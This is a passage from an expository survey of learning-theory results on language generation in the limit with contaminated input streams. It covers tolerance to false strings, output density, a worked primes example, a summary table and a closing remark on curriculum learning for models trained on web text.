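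A single false string breaks this algorithm by eliminating K. Raman and Raman proved in *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) that every countable collection remains learnable if there are finitely many false strings. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues give a short proof in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025). The learner adds to its list every language that can be made from a listed one by adding or removing finitely many strings. The longer list is still countable, and the contaminated stream is a clean presentation of one of its languages. The false strings in that language have all appeared after a finite time, so the learner no longer outputs them.

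Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, consider learners that must succeed by a deadline that does not depend on the order of the strings. They found collections for which this is possible with a clean stream but not with one false string. If a collection tolerates one false string, it tolerates any fixed number, though the deadline may grow. Without a deadline, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang found in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) that each additional false string can rule out more collections. These losses affect only uncountable collections.

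Mehrotra and colleagues proved that every countable collection remains learnable with infinitely many false strings, as long as their share among the first n strings tends to zero. This holds even if the adversary also leaves out infinitely many true strings. The learner has only ever seen finitely many strings, so it can never verify that the share tends to zero. Instead, it ranks the languages and moves one down each time too many of the strings fall outside it. The true language K moves down only finitely often, while languages that do not fit the stream keep moving down.

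If the share of false strings can stay at a constant c, some finite collections of languages become impossible for any learner. Suppose c = 0.34 and the collection has three languages, each containing all whole numbers except those that leave a particular remainder (0, 1 or 2) when divided by 3. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. A third of these numbers are false for each language, so any of the three could be the true language K. Every number the learner could output is missing from one of the languages, so for at least one choice of K the learner makes mistakes forever.

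### Valid text and full coverage

A learner can succeed in this game while producing very little of K. A program that writes only "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English. Kleinberg and Wei measured density, the share of K that the outputs cover when K's strings are listed in a fixed order. On a clean stream, some learner reaches a density of at least 1/8 for every countable collection, and another keeps returning to 1/2.

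Finitely many false or missing strings do not reduce these densities, but infinitely many false strings can reduce coverage to zero, even if their share of the stream tends to zero. Suppose K is either all whole numbers or only the primes. The adversary shows primes, and inserts the other numbers at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. This stream contains no false strings if K is all whole numbers, and the share of false strings tends to zero if K is the primes. Because K might be the primes, the learner must output only primes from some point on. Primes make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers, so the learner's coverage is zero if K is all whole numbers.

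| False strings in the stream | Can the learner always produce valid strings? | Can it always cover a positive share of K? |
|---|---|---|
| None, or finitely many | yes | yes, at least 1/8 |
| Infinitely many, share tending to zero | yes | no |
| Constant share c | no | no |
| Share tending to zero, bounded order | yes | yes, nearly 1/(2M) |

The table covers countable collections and follows Mehrotra and colleagues. In its last row, the adversary cannot show difficult strings too early. For some constant M, the n-th string, if valid, must be among the first Mn strings of K in the fixed order. This rules out the attack with primes, because the n-th prime is about n ln n, which eventually exceeds Mn. If K is all whole numbers and M = 10, a stream made almost entirely of primes breaks the limit after about 7,000 strings. Under this limit, no learner can guarantee a density above 1/M.

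Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that curriculum learning, which shows a model easy examples before hard ones, may help language models tolerate contaminated web text. Their theorem does not show this for real models, and it sets no limit on how long the learner takes to succeed. The learner also receives no prompts and chooses what to write, so it can avoid any string it is unsure about, whereas a user can give a real model a prompt that contains the trigger.
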